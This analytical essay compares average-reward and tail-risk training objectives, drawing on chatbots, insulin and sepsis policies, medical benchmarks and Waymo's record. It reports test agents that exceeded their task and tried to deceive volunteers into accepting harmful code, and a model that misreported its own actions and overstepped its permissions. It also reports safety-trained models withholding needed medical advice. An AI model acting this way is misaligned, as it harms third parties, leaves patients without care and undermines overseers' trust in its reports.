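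In OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations, an automated grader found that 91% of the updated model's responses about suicide and self-harm met the standard, compared with 77% before the update. OpenAI selected these conversations because they were likely to provoke failures, so the remaining 9% is a poor estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use. Clinicians who reviewed responses about suicide and self-harm found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated model than from GPT-4o. Across the mental-health topics, the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, which limits how precisely any reward based on their judgements can measure harm.

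The shares also show why an A/B test can miss severe harm. A test with 10,000 users would include about 15 people with signs of suicidal planning. If a new model lost the approval of all 15, the overall approval rate would fall by 0.15 percentage points. At an approval rate of 80%, the standard error is 0.4 points, so the drop would be too small to detect. It could be even smaller, because a vulnerable user may well approve of a harmful answer.

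OpenAI's remedy combined several of the approaches in this dispute. The company worked with clinicians to write detailed guides to good and bad responses for each kind of distress, and trained the model to follow them. It also sent some sensitive conversations to safer models and expanded access to crisis hotlines. The figures for real traffic don't separate the effect of the training from the effects of the other measures. Neither this account nor the company's accounts of the GPT-4o update describe training on a tail objective such as CVaR.

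### Agents that exceeded their task

A chat assistant usually harms people through what they read, but an agent can act on people who never chose to use it. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had done this. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents on the live internet, across 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive volunteers into accepting harmful code into a public software project. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

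| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The rate of ten runs in 122, about 8%, doesn't estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, an error in the instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve within the agent's limits. The runs weren't independent either, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. Even if the runs had been independent, 44 clean runs across the other five models would show only that their pooled failure rate was probably below 7%, by the 3/n rule.

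AISI thinks the agents acted this way mainly because they persisted in trying to complete a difficult task. Its report doesn't compare training methods, so it can't show whether average-reward training caused this behaviour. It does suggest a problem for any objective whose reward depends only on whether the agent finished the task, because deceiving people doesn't lower that reward. With such a reward, CVaR would put the failed runs in the tail and give the most weight to tasks the agent could not complete. AISI has reason to believe that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break limits, so this extra weight could increase the harm unless the reward also penalised unsanctioned actions.

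The incident supports both sides of the dispute about protection outside training. A human reviewer blocked the most serious attempt, and AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. But the activity had begun three days earlier, and AISI's general security monitoring detected it only after the fact. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow. A defender of better training can add that the developers' filters were off, as they may be whenever a trusted tester or an employee uses a model. Safety then depends more on what the model learned in training.

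### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Two months later, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of an agent after internal tests, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. It had also improved in some ways. It was less likely to give up when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*.

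OpenAI held the model to a separate standard for staying within its authority and communicating honestly, and the model fell short. If the company had used one overall score, greater persistence could have made up for less honest reporting. The standard worked like a constraint, but people applied it after training and the algorithm did not enforce it. In the earlier GPT-4o decision, good overall results had outweighed a specific concern.

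The earlier GPT-6 Astra gives some support for correcting the reward. OpenAI reported that it stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and credited improvements ranging from pre-training data to grading during reinforcement learning. Because OpenAI changed several things together, the comparison doesn't show how much the grading contributed. The problems with GPT-6.1 also show that the next version may not keep such gains.

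OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed it only after cutting off their internet access. Cutting off access limits the damage an agent can do during training, whatever its reward encourages. Agents often need outside tools once they are released, so OpenAI can't rely on the same restriction then.

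## Evidence from healthcare

Systems that learn to treat patients usually get their reward from a formula applied to a measurement, such as blood glucose, or from a record of whether the patient survived. Most use no human preference data, so they show how averaging affects rare harm without a reward model learned from comparisons. People's judgements matter more for language models that give medical advice, though the evidence there comes mostly from tests, not training.

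### Insulin dosing

People with type 1 diabetes can't produce insulin and have to dose themselves. Too little insulin leads to high blood glucose and chronic complications, and too much leads to low glucose, which can cause coma or death. An artificial pancreas connects a glucose sensor to an insulin pump through an algorithm that chooses the doses. Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, trained such an algorithm on simulated patients. They scored each glucose reading $b$, in milligrams per decilitre, with an existing risk function:

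$$\mathrm{risk}(b) = 10\,\Big[3.5506\,\big((\ln b)^{0.8353} - 3.7932\big)\Big]^2.$$

(The paper's printed version has a misplaced bracket and an extra digit. The version here gives the stated value of 25 at both 70 and 280.) The function penalises low glucose more steeply than high glucose.

Suppose a cautious controller holds a patient's blood glucose at 180 mg/dL, the top of the target range. A tighter controller holds her glucose at 140, but one day in 30 gives too much insulin and leaves her at 40, a life-threatening level, for five hours.

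| Measure | Cautious controller | Tighter controller |
|---|---|---|
| Average glucose | 180 | 139 |
| Average risk score | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| Average risk score on the worst tenth of days | 3.5 | 5.9 |

The tighter controller has the better average, and would keep it until it left the patient at 40 for about an hour a day. The cautious controller does better on CVaR at 0.1. It would also do better under a limit on the lowest reading, or on an average that scored a reading of 40 at more than about 500 instead of 84.

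### Planning for the mean and for the tail

*Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026; a different group from those behind Ra-DPO and the Rényi penalties) directly compares the two objectives. The controller considers many possible series of doses, predicts the patient's glucose under each, gives the first dose of the best series and then plans again. It repeats each prediction with sensor noise, dosing errors and missing readings. A mean-only planner picks the series with the lowest average cost. The tail-aware planner averages only the highest-cost predictions, such as the worst fifth, and adds a penalty for uncertain predictions.

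In tests on 10 simulated patients, tail-aware planning increased the time spent in the target range by 2.8 percentage points. It reduced the time below range by 2.3 points on average and by 7.4 points in the worst-affected patients, who are the ones supporters of tail objectives would expect to benefit most. Average results improved too, as they did with RA-RLHF, so there was no trade-off between the average and the tail. Perhaps planning for bad predictions protected patients from errors in the controller's model of them. The comparison also introduced the uncertainty penalty and the tail average at the same time, so the tail average may not account for all of the improvement.

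The tail objective still left a lot of harm. Time below range averaged 3.8%, but it was 11.0% in the worst-affected patients, or more than two and a half hours a day. When 5% of the sensor readings went missing at random, it rose to 37.4%, about nine hours a day. In the run that Zhang and colleagues analysed, a separate safety layer with fixed dose limits changed every dose the planner proposed. Those limits clearly provided much of the protection, but they weren't enough for every patient. Zhang and colleagues name patient-specific safeguards as a priority. A fallback for missing readings would address the worst failure more directly than a smaller α.

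An earlier insulin study, *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019), is less informative about the choice between average reward and CVaR than its title suggests. It motivates CVaR with the example of knee replacement, which a patient goes through once. Its algorithm roughly halved the share of training episodes with severe high or low glucose, for example from 11.2% to 4.2% in one simulated patient. But the comparison algorithm also optimised CVaR and differed in how it explored. The study left out an average-reward algorithm because it would pursue a different objective, so the results don't show whether optimising CVaR prevents more severe harm than optimising average reward.

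### A model chosen by its worst reading

Fox and colleagues trained on the average risk score. The results varied widely between stages of training, so it mattered which saved version of the model they used. They tried three ways of choosing it. They counted a 10-day run as a catastrophic failure if glucose fell below 5, a level from which recovery is highly unlikely.

| Version chosen | Runs ending in catastrophic failure |
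|---|---|
| The last one | Almost half |
| Lowest average risk on validation data | Nearly a fifth |
| Lowest average risk among versions that kept glucose at 30 or above | 0.07% |

Fox and colleagues used the same training objective in all three rows. When they chose by the average, some failures remained. A simple limit on the lowest reading, applied after training, removed more than 99% of those failures. This is some of the best evidence in the dispute for a separate constraint, although it comes from a simulator in which patients can't eat when their glucose drops.

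The reward also needed correcting. Every reading earned a negative reward, and an episode ended when glucose reached a dangerous level, so the policy could stop losing points by bringing glucose to that level. With the discount that Fox and colleagues used, the policy would lose about 650 points by keeping a patient alive at a steady risk of 6.5, and could lose fewer if the patient died quickly. They added a penalty of 100,000 points for reaching dangerous levels, which cut the failure rate from 4.2% to 0.2% in a test on six patients. CVaR would not have solved this problem, because the original reward could score an early death as one of the better outcomes.

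Newer work still uses reward scales that would fail the indifference test of Knox and colleagues. In *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, each of a day's 288 steps earns up to 1 point, and a life-threatening low loses 15 points and ends the run. Even a low in the first step therefore loses at most 303 points, the 15-point penalty plus the 288 points the day could have earned. A controller that scored 1 point more than another on every ordinary day could cause such a low about every ten months and still have the higher average. The algorithm doesn't rely on the reward alone, because it also has a separate safety limiter. *Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) also has two protections. It combines a risk-sensitive cost that treats lows and highs differently with a limit on each mealtime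 dose based on the insulin still active in the body.

Testing can miss these failures even in a simulator. One of Fox and colleagues' methods failed in 20 of 9,000 runs, but the first five test seeds contained no failures in 450 runs, or more than 12 years of simulated time. At that failure rate, 450 runs would contain one failure on average, and the chance of seeing none is about 37%. In *In-silico Risk Analysis of Personalized Artificial Pancreas Controllers via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) used methods designed for rare events to estimate the probability of dangerously low blood sugar with about a tenth as many simulations.

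### Sepsis policies learned from hospital records

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers have no simulator for it as credible as the one for diabetes, so they usually learn from the records of past patients. The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. It sorted patients' measurements into 750 states. Every four hours it recommended one of 25 treatments, each combining one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid with one of five dose levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward came only at the end, with 100 points for survival and −100 for death, and didn't rely on anyone comparing two courses of treatment.

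A policy that maximises this average maximises the chance of survival, so small conveniences can't offset deaths in the mean. Evaluating the policy was harder. Researchers couldn't try it on the patients in the records, so they had to estimate its results from patients whose doctors happened to have made similar choices. In the same year, Gottesman and colleagues warned that such estimates can rest on very few patients.

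The number of patients whose treatment matches the policy's recommendations falls quickly as treatment gets longer. Three days of treatment contain 18 four-hour decisions. If doctors chose the recommended treatment 80% of the time, independently at each decision, only about 2% of patients would match throughout, or about 72 in a test set of 4,000. If the policy's advice killed one patient in 1,000 who would otherwise have lived, those 72 would probably include no such death. At 50% agreement, only about one patient in 260,000 would match. A tail objective would make the shortage worse, because it would use only the worst outcomes among the few patients who matched. The remedy is a supervised trial, or a policy that stays close to what doctors already do.

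Later work has kept the method and added more human checks. Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, trained an insulin policy called GLUCOSE on the records of 5,228 patients. GLUCOSE learns the whole distribution of outcomes for each dose, but that alone doesn't make a policy cautious. Keramati and colleagues note that methods that learn the distribution had mostly still optimised the expected return.

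Doctors' doses matched GLUCOSE's recommendations 27.3% of the time in the main test data and 20.3% in data from other hospitals. Glucose control was best when the doses matched, possibly in part because doctors and the model agree on patients who are easy to treat. Desman and colleagues trained 200 models and picked the one with the best estimated results on the main test data, which inflates its score there. Its estimated advantage over doctors was 1.29 points on those data and 0.39 on the data from other hospitals.

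Clinicians then rated the recommended doses for 20 patients without knowing their source, and judged GLUCOSE's doses at least as safe as those chosen by human clinicians. This is useful human feedback, but Desman and colleagues used it to evaluate the policy, not to train it. If none of the 20 patients had a dangerous recommendation, the 3/n rule would only show that such recommendations probably occur less than about 15% of the time.

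Clinicians can also influence training by example. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* describes a policy that learned from a reward and from the doses clinicians had given. Those doses restrain the policy much as the reference policy does in RLHF. But if clinicians share a dangerous habit, the policy may learn it.

### Medical dead-ends

*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) argues that hospital records are too limited to show which treatment is best, but may still show which treatments to avoid. A *dead-end* is a state from which the patient will die whatever anyone does next. The patient may remain in such states for some time before dying, so the last chance to help can come well before death.

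To find dead-ends, Fatemi and colleagues train a network with a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else. With no discounting, the average of this reward is minus the probability of death. The network therefore estimates $d(s,a)$, the lowest probability of death that doctors could achieve after giving treatment $a$ in state $s$. In a dead-end, $d(s,a)$ is 1 for every treatment. A second network, trained with a reward of 1 for survival, serves as a check on the first. The method flags a state when both estimates cross set thresholds.

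They then limit how often a policy $\pi$ may choose a treatment:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \le 1 - d(s,a).$$

If a treatment leads to death at least 80% of the time even with the best care afterwards, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. In a dead-end, where every treatment leads to death, the limit is zero for all of them, so the rule can help only before the patient reaches that state.

Both networks learn ordinary averages, and the caution comes from the limit. CVaR would add little here. If a policy has a probability $p$ of ending in death, and death is the only outcome that counts,

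$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = -\min\big(p/\alpha,\; 1\big).$$

CVaR ranks treatments just as the average does when $p$ is below α, but scores every treatment −1 when $p$ is above α. At α = 0.1, it can't distinguish a treatment with a 15% risk of death from one with a 60% risk, which is a serious defect in intensive care. A tail objective becomes useful when outcomes differ in severity, as glucose readings do.

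When applied to intensive-care records of sepsis, the method estimated that 12% of the treatments given to patients who later died had reduced their chances of survival, some as early as 24 hours before death. The networks also flagged serious deterioration four to eight hours before the doctors' recorded interventions. These figures are estimates from past records rather than a trial, and doctors may give some treatments mainly to patients who are already dying. Fatemi and colleagues add that such networks tend to overestimate how well things will go, so the method is more likely to miss a dead-end than to raise a false alarm. The method could warn doctors, who would still choose the treatment.

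### HealthBench and the worst of several answers

Doctors' judgements shape the tests of medical chatbots much more directly. OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. Physicians wrote the rubrics used to score each response.

HealthBench also has a score for reliability, called *worst-at-k*. The model answers each prompt several times, and the score is the expected result of the worst of $k$ answers, averaged over all prompts. If $Q_x$ gives the quantiles of the scores for prompt $x$,

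$$\text{worst-at-}k = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\int_0^1 k(1-q)^{k-1}\, Q_x(q)\, dq\right].$$

The weights $k(1-q)^{k-1}$ fall as the score rises, so worst-at-k is a spectral risk measure applied within each prompt. Suppose a model's answers to a question score 0.8 nine times out of ten and 0.2 otherwise. Their mean score is 0.74, and their worst-at-5 score is about 0.55.

The number $k$ works much like 1/α in CVaR. An error that occurs once in 10,000 answers appears in about one in 1,000 sets of ten, so worst-at-10 gives it about ten times the weight it has in an average, which is still very little. As with CVaR taken within each prompt, prompts that the model answers well can also offset one that it always gets wrong.

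*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that the average scores of leading models had doubled within a year, but that their worst-case performance was a third lower than their average, so a model that averaged 60% would drop to 40%. The models still did not reliably handle emergencies or ask for missing information. Training on CVaR within each prompt, or checking several answers before releasing one, could target occasional bad answers. For questions that the model always gets wrong, a developer would need to pool the prompts or add more of those cases to the training data.

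### Severe errors and missing advice

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) measures how badly a patient might be hurt, which a low rubric score doesn't show. It uses 100 cases based on real questions that doctors had sent to specialists, plus 1,000 variants. Three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible actions from 1 to 9. A score of 9 means that leaving the action out could cause severe harm, and a score of 1 means that taking it could. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed. Ordinary preference comparisons lack anchored severity ratings like these.

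The current version, which includes tests from 2026, covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Following a system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools did best. Across the systems, more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a crucial test.

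Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser that recommends nothing. It risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model they tested. Some of the models' omissions may be less serious than they look, because the automatic grader was strict about advice that a response implied but did not state, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. The figures also describe what could happen if a doctor followed the advice as if it were complete.

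In some arrangements, a second check reduced the errors. Teams of models from different companies did better than models from one company that reviewed their own work, as expected if errors are less correlated across companies. The gains also depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer.

Human review is an imperfect safeguard because a reviewer who can block a dangerous dose can also discard a necessary test. In a randomised study, 101 physicians wrote better plans when they had access to an AI assistant. But they often left out its good advice, and they still scored below many of the AI systems working alone. If they had added every recommendation the assistant made, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and the assistant's own.

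Patients who ask chatbots directly don't have a doctor to review the answer. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which four older models, including GPT-4o, gave unsafe answers to between 5% and 13% of 222 patient questions. Failures this common appear in ordinary tests, so a developer can label and train against them without special methods for rare harms.

### When caution withholds care

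Many methods for limiting harm treat refusals as safe. Chen and colleagues scored them as zero harm when calibrating their filter, and a harm score like the one Liu and colleagues used doesn't penalise them. In medicine, this can push a model towards recommending nothing.

*IatroBench* (2026) scored six models on the harm in what they said and in what they left out. All six scored higher for harm from what they left out. The table shows four of the models.

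| Model | Harm from omission | Harm from commission |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| Mistral Large | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.13 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.28 | 0.60 |

The study had ranked Opus and GPT-5.2 in advance as the two models with the most safety training. Both gave little harmful advice but did much more harm by leaving things out. Caution can't fully explain the omissions, because Llama 4 Maverick left out the most and also gave more harmful advice than either model. It may have known less. Opus also assigned these scores and received the best one for omissions, so an independent grader would make the ranking more convincing.

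A filter that blocks dangerous answers can increase severe harm, because going without advice can also be harmful. Suppose a model's advice risks severe harm in 10% of cases. A filter catches half of those answers and wrongly blocks 15% of the others, so it withholds 18.5% of all answers. If the people affected get no other help and face the 37% risk that Wu and colleagues found for doing nothing, withholding answers risks severe harm in 6.8% of all cases. The dangerous answers the filter misses add 5%, for a total of 11.8%, compared with 10% without the filter.

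A tail objective or a limit on harm would have the same fault if its harm score ignored omissions. If the score counts them, a refusal to answer an urgent question can fall into the tail or exceed the limit. Developers could also send the withheld cases to a clinician. If the clinician's advice risked severe harm 10% of the time, the total would fall to about 6.9%. Wu and colleagues note that specialist care is hard to get in many areas, so developers would also have to count any harm from the wait.

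## Evidence from driving

A driverless car can't avoid risk by refusing to act, because stopping in the wrong place can cause a crash. Driverless cars also have a public injury record, which chat assistants and medical software mostly lack. Human preferences probably had only a small influence on the driving behind that record, so it is better evidence about averages and rare harm than about learning from human feedback.

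### Which driving style people prefer

Early research on preferences dealt with comfort and style. For *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* (2017), Basu and colleagues had people drive in a simulator and then ride in simulated cars with different driving styles. People tended to prefer a style that they believed was their own but was actually more defensive. A car that copied its owner would therefore drive more aggressively than the owner wanted, which is a reason to ask for preferences as well as recording demonstrations. But participants were judging ordinary manoeuvres, so the study reveals little about how people would weigh a crash.

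### Ratings of rare scenes

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, has since published human ratings of much harder situations. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 short clips for testing end-to-end planners, which turn camera images directly into a path for the car. The clips show scenes such as furniture on the road, a cyclist losing control or a pedestrian hidden by bad weather. In a trial of the selection method on 6.4 million miles of driving logs, automated searches kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those. Such scenes therefore make up about 0.03% of driving.

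For each rated scene, a model proposes up to 64 paths covering the next five seconds. Trained raters score three of these paths, at least one of which is good, from 0 to 10. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. Raters can deduct more when several faults occur together.

Unlike ordinary comparisons, these ratings use a fixed scale, but the scale is short. A path loses as many points for a safety fault alone as for needless braking and slow progress combined. A path that ends in a collision would often lose points for a late reaction too, and perhaps for breaking the law, but its score can't fall below zero.

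A new planner's path then gets a score based on how close it comes to the rated ones. If a rated path has score $s$, a nearby path earns

$$s \times 0.1^{\max(m-1,\;0)}.$$

The method finds $m$ by dividing the new path's distance from the rated one by the permitted distance, once along the road and once sideways, and taking the larger ratio. A path within both permitted distances gets the full $s$, and one at twice the permitted distance gets a tenth of it. The method takes the highest score among the three rated paths, averages it over two moments (three and five seconds ahead), and raises anything below 4 to 4.

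Both the permitted distances and the minimum score of 4 hide severe errors. For a car that starts at 17 mph, a path can be up to 3.3 metres too far along the road after three seconds and still receive the full score. An error of that size could mean hitting a pedestrian instead of stopping in front of her. A path that matches one rated 0 gets a 4, the same as a harmless wrong turn, so neither the mean nor CVaR can distinguish the two if calculated only from these scores.

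### Training planners on the ratings

Some developers already use the ratings as a reward. Xu and colleagues compare three planners built on the same family of language models. Poutine, which used GRPO to raise the rating-based score, reached 7.99. AutoVLA, which used GRPO to stay close to the recorded car's path, scored 7.56. HMVLM, which used no reinforcement learning, scored 7.74. Xu and colleagues credit much of Poutine's larger gain from reinforcement learning to its reward. But the three planners used different training data, and Poutine was graded on the measure it was trained to raise, so its lead is weak evidence of safer driving.

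The scores also give little information about the worst scenes. A planner that scored 9 on 80% of scenes and the minimum of 4 on the rest would average 8.0, slightly more than Poutine. The test can't detect collisions either, because no car follows the predicted paths.

All three planners write out their reasoning before choosing a path. Engineers can check this reasoning, but a sensible explanation does not guarantee a sensible manoeuvre. The main finding of *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), which presents another dataset of rare scenes, is that the models' driving does not yet match the reasoning they give.

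### How much of a real car preferences shape

Waymo has released ratings for 479 scenes to other developers. It may use many more internally, but such ratings can plausibly shape only part of a deployed car's software. They can influence how much room the car leaves a cyclist or how hard it brakes, but they don't train it to detect the cyclist, and they affect its predictions of the cyclist's next move only indirectly, if at all.

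Waymo described some of the other parts in a recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. Its software predicts what other road users intend and includes features designed to keep the car from blocking buses (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Rules like these can override a planner's preferred path. Simulation lets engineers replay a rare scene thousands of times with small changes and count the collisions, which people rating single paths can't do. A developer can use all of these without collecting human comparisons.

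### Passing a hidden crossing

Tail-sensitive planning applies CVaR to the possible results of a manoeuvre. Suppose a parked van hides a crossing from an approaching car. The car can cover the next 30 metres at 25, 15 or 5 mph. Compared with 25 mph, driving at 15 mph adds 1.8 seconds to the trip and driving at 5 mph adds 10.7 seconds. The car hits a pedestrian once in 1,000 passes at 25 mph, once in 20,000 at 15 mph, and never at 5 mph. The penalty is 1 point for each second of delay and 1,000 points for a collision.

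| Speed | Mean cost | CVaR, worst 1% of passes | CVaR, worst 0.1% of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | **1.0** | 100 | 1,000 |
| 15 mph | 1.85 | **6.8** | 51.8 |
| 5 mph | 10.7 | 10.7 | **10.7** |

The lowest cost in each column is in bold. A planner that minimises the mean cost drives past at full speed, one that uses CVaR at 0.01 slows to 15 mph, and one that uses CVaR at 0.001 crawls.

A defender of the average would object that a 1,000-point penalty makes hitting a pedestrian only as bad as a 17-minute delay. The speed with the highest average reward is also 15 mph if the penalty is 100,000 points, but it drops to 5 mph if the penalty is a million, so a developer who corrects the reward can make the car crawl too.

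Over a journey past 40 such vans, slowing to 15 mph adds 72 seconds and slowing to 5 mph adds about seven minutes. Hesitation can also endanger people the calculation leaves out, such as a driver behind who expects the car to keep moving. On Waymo's safety dashboard, front-to-rear crashes with injuries are 48% below the human benchmark, compared with 82% for all crashes with injuries. Front-to-rear crashes now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. The dashboard doesn't show how many of them followed hesitant braking, but a planner that considers only harm to pedestrians would not account for any that did.

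### The child in Santa Monica

In a real case similar to the example, a Waymo car struck a child near her elementary school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. She had got out of a car in a queue and run across the road in front of the Waymo, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). She reported minor injuries.

*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's defense of the car. The company said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Using a model, it estimated that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

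That comparison starts when the child appears and takes the approach speed as given, but a careful driver might have gone more slowly past a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time. Equally hard braking over a fixed distance reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph is a reduction of 17² − 6² = 253. At 15 mph the square of the speed is only 225, so the same braking from the same point would have stopped the car before it reached the child. Driving the previous 30 metres at 15 mph instead of 17 would have taken about half a second longer. NHTSA's investigation covers how the car is meant to behave in school zones, as well as what it did after the impact.

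### Tail risk in simulated driving

Researchers have long cited driving as a reason to train on tails, but much of the testing has been on other tasks. In *RAIL*, Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017) found that policies trained to imitate an expert's demonstrations often had more very bad episodes than the expert. They added CVaR of the worst tenth of episodes to the training objective, and the new policies had lower tail risk on simulated control tasks such as making a robot walk. None of the five tasks involved driving. In training, an episode's cost depended on how unlike the expert's behavior it looked, not on how much harm it did.

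A newer method with the same abbreviation does concern driving, but it puts the caution outside the objective. Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, calculate a risk score while the car drives. It combines three warning signs: a mismatch between planned and actual steering, a short time to collision, and unusual readings from the laser sensor. When the score passes a threshold, the system blends the policy's action with a safer one, such as lower speed, and a person can always take over. The risk score is

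$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{3} (1 - w_i r_i),$$

where each warning $r_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. Wasif and colleagues intend one strong warning to be enough to raise the score. But with equal weights, an imminent collision raises it only to 0.33 if the other two signs are at zero, and even three maximum warnings give just 0.70. The threshold therefore has to be low, or the most urgent sign needs most of the weight.

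In one simulator, the system completed 85% of its test drives. When Wasif and colleagues then attacked it, the car crashed or left the road within three seconds of 34% of attacks that altered the steering or acceleration commands, and 11% of those that made the laser sensor report a false obstacle. The researchers report better results than with several other methods, including ones that limit average cost. The system combines the protection with changes to the training, so these figures don't measure the effect of the protection alone. They are also failure rates under deliberate attack in a simulator, which provide little evidence about one-in-a-million accidents.

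### Miles needed for proof

Driving on real roads provides more relevant evidence, but slowly. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated that driverless cars would need to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. This figure follows from the 3/n rule. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

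Waymo's fleet is much larger and had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo's dashboard compares the fleet's crashes, regardless of fault, with those of average human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
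| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The first row implies about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because with 3 observed crashes, the 95% upper limit on the expected number is about 9, far below 58.

Waymo produced this comparison itself, but it used crash reports that outsiders can check. It also did not adjust for unreported serious human crashes, which if anything understates Waymo's advantage. The comparison is weaker because it covers a limited range of roads. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance. The human benchmark excludes freeways.

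The record can't simply be put into Kalra and Paddock's calculation, because the first row combines deaths with serious injuries. Waymo also keeps changing its software, so the total includes miles from many versions, and a new release can introduce a fault that the earlier miles could not have revealed. Waymo said in an earlier update that it was driving over 4 million miles a week. At 4 million a week, a single version would take about 69 weeks to drive 275 million miles.

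### Two standards of safety

Results like Waymo's meet a common standard, that a fleet should be safer on average than human drivers. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) that developers should also avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people, and that their cars should not drive in ways that would be negligent in a human. Under this stricter standard, a car should pose no unreasonable risk in any situation its developer can foresee.

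Suppose human drivers would have killed ten people over some distance, including one child at a school bus. A driverless fleet kills five people over the same distance, and four of them are children at school buses. The fleet passes the average standard because it halves the total deaths. It fails the situation standard because it kills four times as many children at school buses. Someone who runs a red light can't excuse it by pointing to years of careful driving, and Koopman would hold a company to the same rule.

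Defenders of the average reply that delay also causes deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and David Groves modelled different release dates for driverless cars. They found that releasing the cars when they were only slightly safer than human drivers would usually save more lives in the long run than waiting until they were nearly perfect. Waymo makes a similar case from its own data, estimating that its fleet prevents about one serious-injury crash every eight days.

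The two standards conflict most when the only choice is to run the whole fleet or none of it. But a developer can often restrict the cars only in the dangerous situation and keep them running elsewhere.

### The school-bus recall

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In September 2025, Waymo cars began driving on too early after stopping for such buses. The recall report traces this to a release that changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. The software wrongly treated the cars as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved them to clear the way.

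A feature meant to make the cars drive considerately therefore led them to break a safety law. Waymo knew of 12 police citations related to the fault between late September and mid-November. Its fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week when NHTSA opened its first investigation that October, so this was roughly one citation for every 1.5 million miles. Waymo knew of no collisions related to the fault, so a crash rate would not have revealed it.

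A planner trained on CVaR could also have missed the violation if its costs covered only collisions, since none of these episodes ended in one. A developer would have to give the violation itself a high cost for such an episode to fall in the tail. Waymo's remedy works more like a constraint, because the software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for the bus.

Waymo installed the fix in all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025 and filed the recall in December, but the violations continued. Blad reports that by late January, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 violations since the start of the school year.

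One later case shows how a human check can fail. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. It prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether the bus was a school bus with active signals. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator, the worker wrongly answered "No" and the car, which had been right to stop, drove past.

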